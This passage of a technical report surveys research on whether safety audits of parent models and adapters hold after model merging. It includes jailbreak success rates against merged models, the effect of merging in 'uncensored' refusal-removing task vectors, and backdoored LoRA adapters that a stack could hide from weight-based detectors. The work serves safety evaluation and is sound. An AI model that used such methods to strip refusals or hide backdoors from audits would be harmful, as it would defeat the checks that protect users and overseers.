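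At the peak, the interpolated network is more accurate than the nearer parent, but it also makes new errors. Out of 10,000 test images, it got about 60 right that the parent had got wrong, and about 40 wrong that the parent had got right. A component audit that recorded those 40 correct answers would be wrong about the merged network on those images.

Ordinary sampling could easily miss a gain of 0.18 points. Testing only the parents and the midpoint would miss it altogether, because the peak lies near the ends. Even a test at the peak needs many images. If accuracy is around 95% and each network is tested on a separate sample of 10,000 images, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 0.3 points, which is larger than the gain. Distinguishing the gain from chance at the usual 95% level would take roughly 110,000 images per network. Testing both networks on the same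 images reduces the standard error to about 0.1 points, so 10,000 images are barely enough. Kiss and colleagues could see the peak clearly because they averaged 100 measurements.

A dip of the same size would matter in a safety test, because adding 0.18 percentage points to a failure rate of 0.1% would almost triple it. When the interpolated classifier's answer differed from its parent's, it was the parent's second choice in about 111 of 120 cases. If a language model only narrowly prefers to refuse, its second choice may be to comply. Whether refusals behave like image labels is an open question, but the classifiers show that new errors can appear even when the accuracy curve has no visible drop.

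### A sweep from base to instruct model

The gap between ordinary performance and safety can be much larger in language models. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* interpolated between the base and instruct versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B in steps of 10%. It measured safety with ToxiGen, a test of toxic language where higher scores are better, and WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge where lower scores are better. The table compares ToxiGen with two measures of ordinary performance, IFEval (following instructions) and MMLU-Pro (difficult questions across many subjects). The performance figures are for SLERP merges.

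| Weight on the instruct model | Gemma, ToxiGen | Gemma, IFEval | Gemma, MMLU-Pro | Qwen, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (base) | 43.2 | 19.4 | 42.4 | 60.3 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 47.5 | 44.1 | 58.5 |
| 70% | 54.6 | 55.5 | 43.2 | 58.3 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 76.2 | 41.4 | 58.1 |
| 100% (instruct) | 86.4 | 77.1 | 39.8 | 82.8 |

With 10% of the base model mixed in, Gemma followed instructions almost as well as before and answered slightly more of the difficult questions correctly. But its ToxiGen score fell by 28 points to 58, a drop that a developer who tested only ordinary performance would have missed. If the score had changed in a straight line between the two models, it would have been about 82.

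Qwen's ToxiGen score fell by almost as much at the same point, and every Qwen merge scored slightly below both parents. On WMDP, where a higher score is worse, the highest-scoring merge exceeded both parents for Gemma (58.8, against 56.2 and 56.4) and for Qwen (62.5, against 60.8 and 58.4). These exceptions to the paper's "safety floor" are all smaller than three points and may be noise, but they mean the floor can't be treated as a guarantee for every measured score.

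The sweep suggests a risk in merging an instruct model with a model from the same base that had no safety training. Equal averaging halves the instruct model's task vector, and when the sweep halved Gemma's, its ToxiGen score was back at the base model's level. The sweep does not predict the merged model's exact score, because the other parent's task vector would also affect it. If both parents are fine-tuned from the instruct model, the average keeps the original safety training in full and adds only the parents' later changes. The question is then how far those changes can go before safety fails.

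### Safety basins

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added random changes to the weights of four aligned chat models. For each setting, they ran 80 harmful requests and searched the answers for phrases typical of refusals. Small changes left safety intact, but beyond a certain size safety collapsed almost in a single step, while performance on ordinary tasks declined gradually. They called the region where the model remains safe a "safety basin" and found that fine-tuning preserves safety as long as the model stays inside it.

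For a merge, the simplest picture is a round basin of radius 1 centred on an aligned base model. Suppose two parents have task vectors of length 0.8 at right angles to each other. Both parents lie inside. Their average is at a distance of

$$\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.4^2} \approx 0.57$$

from the centre, which is inside, while the sum of their task vectors reaches

$$\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.8^2} \approx 1.13$$

which is outside. A ball is convex, so every average of models inside it stays inside, whatever the angle between them. To guarantee the same for the sum of two task vectors at any angle, each vector could be at most 0.5 long. If this picture were accurate, a developer could certify a merge with a ruler.

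The measured basin depends on a coarse test. A model that refuses all 80 requests could still fail to refuse up to 3.7% of such requests, at 95% confidence. The search for refusal phrases can also mistake other text for a refusal. When Peng and colleagues gave a base model the chat model's format, it repeated the safety instructions in its prompt, and the search counted this as refusing.

The basin is also wider in some directions than in others. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety survives large moves along the line from the unaligned to the aligned model, but only small moves in the directions that fine-tuning on harmful examples takes. Suppose the basin is an ellipse that extends 1 unit along that line and 0.2 units across it. One parent moves 0.8 along and 0.1 across, and the other moves 0.15 across. Both parents are inside the basin, but the sum of their task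 vectors lies 0.25 across, which is outside, even though its length is only 0.84. The length of a task vector is therefore not enough to show that a model is inside the basin.

Random changes reveal little about these narrow directions. In a space with billions of dimensions, nearly every random direction is almost perpendicular to the alignment direction. Peng and colleagues found that safety tolerates random changes well, so the weakness must lie in only some of the perpendicular directions. Training easily moves a model in those directions. Peng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which training on ten harmful examples was enough to make Llama 2 stop refusing.

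The width of a safety basin can depend on the safety test. Peng and colleagues found that Llama 2's refusals stayed intact for some distance towards its base model, in line with Yang and colleagues' account. Gemma's ToxiGen score fell by 28 points in the first tenth of the path towards its base model. These results don't contradict each other, because the models and tests differ, but finding a basin for refusals does not guarantee that a model will avoid toxic language.

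A parent can also pass its own audit even though a small change to its weights could make it unsafe. Peng and colleagues measure how well a model's safety tolerates such changes with a score called VISAGE, which averages the safety margin over random weight changes. The four chat models all complied with 2.5% or less of 520 harmful requests, yet their VISAGE scores differed enough to rank how well they would withstand fine-tuning. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found that harmless training data can reduce this tolerance. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on 3,000 randomly chosen examples from a public dataset of ordinary instructions. Its VISAGE score fell from 78.5 to 57.0, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 2.1% to 12.7%. When they instead chose examples with a moderate effect on the weights, the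 score fell only to 65.5 and the success rate rose to 5.8%.

A developer might protect a merge by keeping updates away from the directions that matter for safety. Yang and colleagues penalise movement across the alignment direction during fine-tuning. On training data with 10% harmful examples, this reduced Llama 2's harmful answers from 17.6% to 4.0% without lowering its accuracy on the main task. But Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested five Llama and Qwen models for a set of directions that affects safety but not other abilities, and found none. The strongest directions of the alignment update amplified both useful and harmful training. Removing those directions from an update trained on mathematics and harmful examples reduced both mathematical ability and harmfulness.

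These findings are compatible, because a penalty can improve safety on average without isolating a safety direction. But neither finding gives auditors a boundary they could check before a merge. Measurements along a few lines through the centre cannot show that every model in a region is safe, or that the region is convex.

Attack results are also local to the tested weights. Peng and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts (inputs designed to make a model ignore its safety training) often stopped working after slight changes to the weights. Attacks that an auditor found against the parent models may therefore fail on the merged model. This offers little assurance, since an attacker can design new prompts for the merged model, or prompts that work on several nearby models at once.

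### Bounds for a whole family of merges

A developer who can run merged models can certify many of them with one set of prompts. Suppose the developer lists 1,000 combinations of merge weights in advance, runs every resulting model on the same 10,000 independent prompts, and publishes the best one. Its measured failure rate is likely to be too low, because the developer picked it partly for its luck on those prompts. The union bound corrects for this. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 measurements is badly off is at most the sum of the individual chances, so a total risk of 5% leaves 0.005% for each measurement. With *M* settings, *n* prompts and a total risk of δ, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on sampling error) gives a margin of

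$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(40{,}000)}{20{,}000}} \approx 0.023$$

All 1,000 measured rates are then within 2.3 percentage points of the true ones, with 95% confidence. This margin grows slowly with the number of settings searched, from 1.4 points for a single model to 3.0 for a million settings.

The bound is tighter if the chosen model fails on none of the *n* test prompts. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is then about 10/*n* if it was chosen from 1,000 models, compared with the usual 3/*n* for a single model. With 10,000 prompts, 10/*n* is 0.1%.

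*Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (Kim, Gouk and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to merges whose weights are learned from data. Bounds of this kind usually become useless for large networks, because training adjusts so many weights that the model could have memorised its examples. A merge adjusts only a few numbers, and the bound depends on how many there are, not on the size of the models. Choosing one setting from a fixed list of *M* adds ln *M* to the numerator of the bound, as in the formula above. For merge weights that can take any value, Kim and colleagues use a PAC-Bayes bound, which loosens as the learned weights move further from a starting guess made without the data.

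They tested this on Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, combined with three of its fine-tuned versions. With 100 examples per task, the merged model's error on questions about sports was 20.0%, and the bound guaranteed at most 42.9%. On a navigation task, the error was 49.2% and the bound was 58.4%. These guarantees are loose but informative for a model of this size with so few examples. For image classifiers, a few thousand examples brought the guaranteed error to within five percentage points of the error on the training examples.

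The method works less well as merges become more flexible. Merging seven image models with separate merge weights for each layer meant learning 196 weights from 100 examples, and the bounds no longer ruled out any error rate. Kim and colleagues recovered useful bounds by making the search favour merge weights close to the starting guess, or by using half of the examples to choose a better starting guess. On satellite images, the second approach guaranteed an error of at most 48.3%, while the measured error was 33.3%.

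Most of these certificates also apply to an unusual model that draws slightly different merge weights at random for each prediction. A developer who publishes one fixed model needs the version for a finite list of merge settings. Kim and colleagues tested that version with 20 to 100 settings and found its bounds somewhat looser. Both versions bound the error on new examples from the same source as the test data, so an audit on ordinary questions would not cover harmful requests.

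Each certificate rests on running merged models, so none of these guarantees transfers from the parents' audits. In the example with 1,000 settings, the developer needs ten million runs, and the parents' audits do not reduce that number. The certificate also covers only the listed settings. Extending it to the merge weights in between would require a limit on how quickly behaviour changes along the path, and Gemma's ToxiGen score changed by 28 points between two neighbouring settings.

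## Experiments on merged language models

Researchers have learned most about merging and safety by merging real models and repeating the parents' tests on the result, because the mathematical bounds are weak for large models. An auditor might hope these experiments support at least a modest rule, such as that a merged model is never less safe than its least safe parent.

### Merges less safe than every parent

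Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, ran what they believed was the first study of safety in merged language models. They gave each model 1,733 unsafe prompts and used a classifier, Llama Guard 2, to count the safe answers. Of the models they merged, Mistral and Llama 3 were general-purpose chat models, and the others were specialists with lower safety scores.

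The table shows models merged with TIES, with merge weights chosen in three ways: a broad manual search, an automatic search for weights that gave good answers to specialist questions, and the same automatic search with examples of refusals added.

| Parents | Parents' safe answers | Manual search | Automatic search | Automatic search with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, MAmmoTH (science) | 91.5%, 64.8% | 72.7% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
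| Llama 3, OpenBioLLM (biology) | 97.9%, 48.3% | 89.3% | 79.8% | 96.0% |
| Mistral, WizardMath, MAmmoTH | 91.6%, 80.0%, 65.0% | 76.5% | 49.1% | 76.6% |

Two of these merges break the rule. The worse one combined three models and gave safe answers to 49.1% of the prompts, 16 percentage points below its least safe parent. A DARE version of the same merge scored 48.3%. The automatic search scored merges only on specialist knowledge, so it could choose merge weights that weakened refusals.

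The result does fit a weaker rule. If models have linear outputs, a merge's failure rate can be no higher than the sum of its parents' failure rates. That sum is 63% here, and the three-model merge failed on 51%. But a ceiling of 63% is useless to an auditor, and it isn't guaranteed to hold for real models.

Adding refusals to the search helped in every case, although no merge matched its safest parent. Hammoud and colleagues warn that users may wrongly assume the improved merges are perfectly safe. They recommend testing every parent before merging and running safety checks again before deployment.

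### Two safety skills in one model

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, merged two parent models fine-tuned from Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small instruction-tuned Google model. One parent was trained to grade medical prompts on four levels of harm, and the other to refuse adversarial (jailbreak) prompts. The researchers merged them with equal weights, using four methods. They then retrained the refusing parent on about 9,000 examples instead of 262,000, to match the amount of data used for the classifying parent, and repeated every merge.

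| Model | Correct harm grades | Adversarial prompts refused | Correct harm grades, equal data | Adversarial prompts refused, equal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 0.3% | 28.7% |
| Classifying parent | 77.0% | 0.8% | 77.0% | 0.8% |
| Refusing parent | 0.8% | 88.0% | 0.4% | 77.0% |
| Averaging | 12.7% | 81.1% | 10.5% | 58.8% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 10.5% | 58.8% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 0.4% | 69.2% |
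| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 20.0% | 29.2% |

The experiment tested whether each parent's strength survives merging. The parents were not both safe on every measure, since the classifying parent refused almost nothing. In the first run, refusal mostly survived, at 81% to 85%, but harm classification fell from 77.0% to at most 12.9%. Scores so far below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four grades suggest that the merged models often gave no usable grade. They may therefore have lost the answer format as well as the ability to recognise harm.

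The two task vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so the parents' updates did not oppose each other overall. In every layer, the refusing parent's update was four to five times as large as the classifying parent's. TIES favours larger changes, and when the updates conflicted over a weight's direction, it chose the refusing parent's direction 73.5% of the time. SLERP nearly matched plain averaging because the models' full weights pointed in almost the same direction, so the experiment effectively compared three methods.

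The sizes of the task vectors explain the TIES result better than the averaging result. Averaging halves both task vectors regardless of length, and the Gemma-3-12B sweep suggests that the classifying skill might not survive at half strength even without a second parent. Averaging the classifying parent with its own base model would show how much of the loss comes from the halving alone. As a different check, Choudhary and colleagues propose scaling the two task vectors to equal length before merging them.

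Equal data did not restore classification, and refusal fell too. The refusing parent's score fell by 11 points, from 88.0% to 77.0%. The DARE merge's refusal rate fell by 56 points, to 29.2%, about the same as the untrained base model's. Some of that drop may be due to DARE's random deletions. Still, an auditor who had concluded from the first run that refusal survives merging would have been badly wrong about the second, even though both runs used the same base model, classifying parent and recipe.

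Inspecting the merged models' structure would not have given a clear warning either. Choudhary and colleagues identified the attention heads (the parts of a model that pass information between words) that each model needed for its task. Every merged model still relied on 49% to 65% of the heads needed by the parent model that could classify, but no merged model could classify.

### Plain refusal tests and attacks

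An auditor who only sends plain harmful requests may miss weaknesses that a determined user would find. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) therefore tested merged models both with plain requests and under attack in *When Skills Meet Safety*. They made 120 merges from three chat models, two added skills, four merging methods and five merge weights. One skill was ordinary mathematics, and the other came from a public "uncensored" version of each chat model, altered to remove its tendency to refuse. An answer counted as harmful only if two separate classifiers both flagged it.

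The table shows how often the task-arithmetic merges complied with 400 plain harmful requests. A merge weight of 0 gives the original chat model and a weight of 1 gives the specialist, so the outer columns show the two parents.

| Chat model and added skill | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 19.5% | 17.5% | 11.7% | 10.0% | 9.8% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 17.0% | 7.5% | 7.0% | 7.7% | 6.0% | 7.5% |
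| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 48.3% | 51.5% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, uncensored | 19.5% | 26.8% | 32.5% | 46.0% | 58.0% | 60.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, uncensored | 17.0% | 18.2% | 24.7% | 30.7% | 38.0% | 53.0% |
| Mistral-7B, uncensored | 48.3% | 50.7% | 57.8% | 59.0% | 62.7% | 65.2% |

Here the worst-parent rule holds almost perfectly, since no merge exceeds its worse parent by more than 0.3 percentage points. But the rates do not mix in proportion to the merge weight. With mathematics added to Mistral at a weight of 0.4, the merged model had a compliance rate of 62%, while proportional mixing would give 55%.

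Adding a mathematics task vector appears to make Qwen and Llama safer, but Ma and colleagues attribute most of that improvement to how the classifiers scored requests for copyrighted text. Results from the four merging methods were within 3.5 points of each other, unlike in the Gemma experiment. Each of these merges adds only one task vector, so TIES has no conflicts between updates to resolve.

Plain requests turned out to be a poor guide to what happens under attack. Ma and colleagues extended the comparison to three more chat models and attacked the mathematics merges on a random 50 of the requests:

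| Chat model with mathematics added | Complied with plain requests | Complied under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 22–24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14% | 70% |
| Phi-4-mini | 14% | 14% |

The Llama range covers several merge weights, and the other rows use a weight of 0.6. Gemma looked safest on plain requests but was among the easiest to break with an attack. A different kind of attack also succeeded more often on Qwen2.5-7B (28%) than on Llama (12%), but it ranked the other models differently, so the exact figures depend on the attack. All the figures are lower bounds, because a stronger attacker could succeed more often.

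Most of this weakness existed before the merge. Under the same attack, the original Gemma complied with 64% of requests, Qwen2.5-7B with 76% and Phi-4-mini with 16%, all close to the rates of their merged versions. Qwen2.5-14B rose from 54% to 70%, but with only 50 requests a difference of that size could be due to chance. A component audit that included attacks would have predicted the results of these merges fairly well, while one limited to plain requests would have missed the problem in both the parent and the merged model. The prediction depends on testing both parents, because adding the uncensored skill to Phi-4-mini raised its rate under attack from 16% to 72%.

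### Merging as a repair

Developers can also use merging to restore safety. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) starts with chat models that have become less safe through fine-tuning on harmless material. It compares each layer's update with the direction from the unaligned base model to the aligned chat model. Where the two differ too much, it blends in the matching layer of an adapter trained on safe answers to harmful requests.

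Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models on mathematics and on medical questions. On one test, 12.5% to 28.3% of the models' answers were then harmful, and the repair reduced this to between 7.5% and 11.1%. Accuracy on the new task usually rose and never fell by more than 0.4 points. Selecting layers by how far their weights had moved, rather than by direction, worked much worse. For Llama 3.1, it cut mathematics accuracy from 78% to 42% and left 17.4% of answers harmful, compared with 8.8% when layers were selected by direction.

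A repair of this kind lowers a failure rate without guaranteeing a limit on it, so it cannot serve as a certificate. Developers must test the repaired model to learn how well the repair worked. Djuhera and colleagues also left out jailbreak attacks, but Ma and colleagues tested them after applying a version of SafeMERGE to the merge of Qwen2.5-7B with its uncensored counterpart. Compliance with plain requests fell from 46.0% to 16.5%, slightly below the original chat model's rate. Under attack, the repaired model still complied with 74% of requests, close to the original's 76%. The repair had removed the damage from the merge but not the original model's vulnerability to jailbreaks.

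### Predicting a merge in advance

Audits of the parents could support a claim about an untested merge if some measurement of the parents reliably predicted the outcome. Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, looked for such a measurement for individual adapters. They trained hundreds of adapters, each correcting one factual error in a small Llama model, then merged each with random sets of others and recorded how often the correction survived. Corrections survived more often when the base model had already come close to the right answer. The size of the adapter's update barely predicted survival (rank correlation 0.10). *MergeBench* (2025), a benchmark of Llama and Gemma merges that includes safety among five skills, likewise reports that merging tends to work better on stronger base models.

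Rahamim and colleagues argue that mergeability belongs to the adapter itself, because adapters with a perfect score kept their corrections when merged with partners of every kind. But an adapter gets a perfect score only by surviving every random set of partners, so this stability is expected. Adapters with middling scores would be a harder test. The merging method also mattered in their experiments, since plain averaging preserved more corrections than the specialised method they mainly used.

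Zhou and colleagues, who dispute this view, checked whether the best predictors are the same across merging methods. For each method, they picked out the five most influential of their 28 measurements. Two methods shared 64% of these on average, but the methods fell into two groups. Weight averaging, DARE and a third method had the same top five, task arithmetic and TIES had a different top five, and the two lists shared only two measurements. A measurement pointed in the same direction for two methods 79% of the time on average, and 57% of the time for the pair that agreed least, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

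Single measurements predicted merged accuracy poorly. The correlation between merged accuracy and the angle between task vectors was below 0.1 for every method, which fits the Gemma experiment, where nearly perpendicular updates still merged badly. Weight distance was also a weak predictor, as it was for the BERT merges. The most consistent predictor was the difference between the parents' gradients, which show how each model's loss responds to small weight changes. Larger differences went with worse merges under all five methods. These results come from image classifiers, so they may not carry over to language models.

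Prediction already works for choosing among merging recipes in large language models. In *SimMerge*, Bolton, Aakanksha and colleagues (2026) trained a small predictor on 240 merges of models with 7 billion weights. It compares the parents' weights and their responses to a few unlabelled prompts, then picks averaging, SLERP or TIES. On 60 new pairs, it identified the best method in 88% of the cases where averaging was best, 83% for SLERP and 68% for TIES. Without retraining, the same predictor improved three-way merges of models with 111 billion weights.

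Even with the chosen method, merged 7-billion-parameter models scored on average 14.5% below the specialist model on the specialist's own task. Picking the best of three merging methods is easier than guaranteeing that the best one is good enough. Bolton and colleagues also predicted only capability.

Ma and colleagues used measurements of the task vectors to predict how much more often attacks would succeed after a merge. They tested each prediction on a chat model left out of the calculation. The predictions were no better than chance, though the data covered only three chat models and two skills.

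They had more success with a simpler warning sign, the share of a task vector that lies in the directions associated with removing refusals. This share was 99% for the uncensored models they used and 0.1% for the mathematics and code models. But another public uncensored model also scored 0.1%, and merging it into Qwen2.5-7B raised compliance with plain harmful requests from 20% to 47%. An ordinary component audit would have caught that model, since the model on its own complied with 63% of those requests.

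### From the merges tried to the next one

Experiments can show how the tested merges usually behave. Any bound on the failure rate of new merges depends on how many merges were tested. If 60 merges drawn at random from some population all pass a safety test, then with 95% confidence at most about 5% of that population would fail it. Testing each merge on more prompts makes the individual results more precise but does not lower this 5% bound.

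The 120 merges in Ma and colleagues' benchmark come from only six pairings of a chat model with a skill, and the merging method made little difference, so they are closer to six independent cases than to 120. Even if all six had passed, the failure rate among similar merges could be as high as 39%.

The next merge would also have to come from the same population as those already tested, but developers merge models to make combinations that nobody has tried. Adding mathematics to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama did not increase harmful answers, so a researcher who had tested only those models would not have expected the rise from 48% to 65% on Mistral. Researchers have also deliberately built models that pass safety tests individually but fail once merged, and a sample of ordinary merges would not represent these cases.

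## Experiments on stacked adapters and inspections of published ones

An adapter has no behaviour until someone adds it to a base model, so every audit of an adapter covers it on only one base. The results may not hold on another base, even a closely related one.

### Adapters made for another base

In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon and colleagues collected public adapters to add to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. Two of the candidates were faulty. One was listed under Llama 3.1, but its configuration file named the older Llama 3 as its base. The other was supposed to improve coding, but its total norm (the overall size of its weight changes) was only 0.02, compared with 1.07 to 16.62 for the four adapters they kept. It changed no test score by more than half a point, so a safety audit of this adapter would have effectively measured the base model.

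The researchers proposed checking that the base named in the configuration file exactly matches the intended base and that the total norm is greater than 1. They then added different sets of adapters to the model, all with merge weights of 1, and tested the resulting models on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

| Adapters added | GSM8K score |
|---|---|
| None | 70.7% |
| Two that passed the checks and the two faulty ones | 49.1% |
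| Four that passed | 61.5% |
| Four that passed and the near-zero adapter | 61.2% |
| Four that passed and the wrong-base adapter | 38.1% |

Replacing the two faulty adapters with sound ones reduced the measured damage from 21.7 to 9.2 points (calculated before rounding). The wrong-base adapter caused nearly all of the difference. The reason is less clear, but size alone might explain part of the damage, since the adapter's norm was 46, almost three times that of the next largest. The paper gives no GSM8K score for this adapter alone, which leaves open whether it would have done as much harm without the other four.

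A quick behavioural test on ten short prompts missed the wrong-base adapter, which changed the model's next-word predictions no more than legitimate adapters did. The name check caught it only because the configuration file was accurate.

Mismatches of this kind are common. Of 80 adapters the researchers took from search results for two popular base models, only 6 passed both checks. Among the 62 that loaded, 41 named a different base. Many of those would work on the base they name, so the figure shows how often a search returns an adapter that doesn't fit rather than how many adapters are defective. An adapter that passes both checks can still be harmful.

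An adapter's behaviour can also change on the right base, depending on how the adapter is applied. A developer can keep it separate or add it permanently to the base weights, which rounds the sums to the precision of those weights. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compared the two versions of 51 saved adapters on 3,406 test prompts. The researchers required in advance that the two versions give the same answer at least 99% of the time and that three main rates differ by at most two points. Only 3 of the 51 adapters met this standard, and agreement ranged from 92.4% to 99.1%.

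With two adapters, even "averaging" has more than one meaning. As *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) explains, averaging the factors *B* and *A* separately and then multiplying them gives a different result from averaging the updates *BA*:

$$\frac{B_1+B_2}{2}\cdot\frac{A_1+A_2}{2} = \tfrac14\,(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1)$$

The last two products belong to neither adapter. For example, if *B*₁ and *A*₁ are both 1, and *B*₂ and *A*₂ are both −1, both adapters make the same update, because 1 × 1 and (−1) × (−1) both equal 1. Averaging the updates gives 1, but averaging the factors gives 0 × 0 = 0, so the merge loses a change that both adapters made.

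### A bad adapter or a bad combination

A merged model can score badly because one adapter was already bad at the task, or because good adapters interfere with each other. To distinguish these causes, Aharon and colleagues also tested adapters alone. The table compares the sum of the separate changes in GSM8K score with the change after adding all the adapters together. (The Llama merge is the one that lost 9.2 points above. That figure comes from a later rerun.)

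| Base model | Change from each adapter alone, in points | Sum | Change from all together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | code −2.2, mathematics −4.7, general language −5.3, medical +1.6 | −10.6 | −10.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | mathematics +2.9, general language −13.3 | −10.4 | −5.1 |

On Llama, the separate effects add up to the full loss, so there is no sign of interference on this task. On Mistral, they add up to twice the actual loss. Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the close match on Llama is partly luck. The effects were also not proportional to the merge weights. With all four Llama updates halved, the merged model scored only 0.2 points below the base model, whereas proportional effects would have left a loss of about 5 points.

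These comparisons work only if someone tests every adapter on every task that matters. On HumanEval, a coding test, the Llama merge lost 18.3 points, while the coding adapter alone lost 3.0. Without HumanEval scores for the other three adapters, we can't tell whether they or the combination caused the rest of the loss.

Aharon and colleagues searched for merge weights using questions from GSM8K's training set and kept the test questions for the final scores, so a lucky choice of weights could not inflate those scores. Their search led to a weight of −0.5 for the mathematics adapter, which means subtracting half of it. Compared with adding all four adapters in full, this gained 8.5 points on the 200 search questions and 6.9 points on the test. Only the test result can fairly be compared with the single-adapter scores.

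### Relevant adapters that do not fit together

Developers with a large library of adapters may let a program choose which ones to combine. *SCALE-LoRA* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) studied this with 97 adapters for FLAN-T5-Large, an older language model. For each of 27 reasoning tasks, the program received five solved examples, retrieved adapters trained on similar material, and chose merge weights that worked well on those examples.

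Zhou and Zhang then kept the adapters and merge weights fixed and changed only the merging method. Adding the updates gave 35.6% correct answers, and TIES gave 29.9%. Their own method, which scored 36.4%, removes the part of each update that overlaps with larger ones and blends the result with the plain sum. They conclude that adapters relevant to a task are not necessarily compatible with each other. The low TIES score shows that the same well-chosen adapters can produce a much worse model when the merging method changes. The evidence that overlap causes the problem is weaker. Removing the overlap corrected 246 of 6,376 answers but made 207 correct ones wrong, and the 95% interval for the average gain runs from −0.7 to 2.2 points.

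Zhou and Zhang also built three different combinations for each task and treated disagreement between their answers as a warning sign. A weighted vote among the three raised the score to 36.9% but took three times as much computation as running one. Zhou and Zhang state that the signal is not calibrated, so an auditor cannot convert a given amount of disagreement into a probability of error. All three combinations draw on the same library and may agree on a wrong answer. Disagreement is still useful because a developer can look for it without knowing the right answers. However, checking for it requires running the combined models, so it is a form of testing rather than transfer.

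Researchers disagree about how often adapters conflict. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) measured how many pairs in sets of 20 adapters pushed the model's internal signals in opposing directions, and concluded that destructive interference was not a dominant effect with its method. This measure would miss updates that push in the same direction and add up to too large a change, like the two that each reduced a refusal margin by 0.6.

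*Mostly Reading* (2026) also found small average effects. The researchers merged 200 pairs of adapters with TIES and sorted the pairs into four groups by how similar their training documents were. Average accuracy changed by between −1.6 and +0.1 points. Neither document similarity nor weight distance predicted which pairs would lose accuracy, with correlations of at most 0.016 in absolute value. An auditor could therefore expect a typical pair to merge well but could not use either measure to identify the exceptions.

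Merge weights add to the uncertainty. *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026) combined an adapter trained on oil-well drilling reports with one trained to answer questions. Some merge weights improved on the question-answering adapter, while others gave a model worse than either adapter alone, and these results varied with the base model. Merging can also introduce new behaviour. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that merged adapters can make a model leak reasoning text, and attributes this to conflicts in the final layers.

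### Screening adapters by their weights

An auditor who could recognise harmful adapters from their weights could screen thousands of files without running a model. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, tested this idea on 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Ten came from ordinary training on good answers. Fourteen came from DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Paul reversed the pairs, so eight adapters learned to prefer harmful answers and six unhelpful ones. Ten came from activation steering, in which Paul calculated a change to the model's internal signals and wrote it into an adapter without training. The last four were left over from a pilot study.

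A classifier used the size, shape and direction of each update to separate normal adapters from altered ones. It made no errors on 11 test adapters, but with so few tests the true error rate could be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence. A classifier trained on the DPO adapters failed on the steered ones, rating every steered adapter as healthier than every DPO adapter. The steered adapters made the model produce gibberish, so this failure may not extend to attacks that work.

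The classifier was less successful at predicting harm. Paul gave the models 330 harmful requests. Models with normal adapters complied with 11.2% on average, those with DPO adapters trained towards harmful answers with 26.6%, and those with DPO adapters trained towards unhelpful answers with 15.3%. The classifier gave both kinds of DPO adapter almost the same high score, although the unhelpful kind was only slightly more harmful than normal. Across 24 adapters, the score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with harmful compliance, which mostly reflects the difference between normal and altered adapters.

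Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, used a larger sample to look for backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. For each of three base models, they fitted a detector to 400 normal and 100 backdoored adapters and tested it on 50 of each. None of the detectors made an error. Because each was tested on only 50 backdoored adapters, it could still miss up to about 6% of similar backdoors. The test covered only two kinds of trigger and assumed an attacker who does not try to evade the detector, and each base model needed its own detector.

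A developer could add two updates together and screen the sum without running the combined model, which would be a form of transfer. But detectors fitted to single adapters may not work on stacks. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that a backdoored update tends to concentrate its strength in one direction. For example, if a backdoored update has strengths of 4 and 1 in its two directions, the strongest accounts for 80% of the total. A normal update might have strengths of 3 and 2, so its strongest accounts for 60%. If all four directions are at right angles, the sum has strengths of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the strongest accounts for only 40%. By this measure, the stack looks more normal than the normal adapter, although it still contains the backdoor. An attacker who deliberately built components to pass separate audits could hide a backdoor even more easily. Paul lists adapters with mixed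 objectives as untested, and a stack is one such mixture.

### Testing every pair

If component audits and weight screens are not enough, a library's owner could test the combinations in advance. The 97 adapters in Zhou and Zhang's library form

$$\frac{97\cdot 96}{2} = 4{,}656 \text{ pairs} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{97\cdot 96\cdot 95}{6} = 147{,}440 \text{ triples}$$

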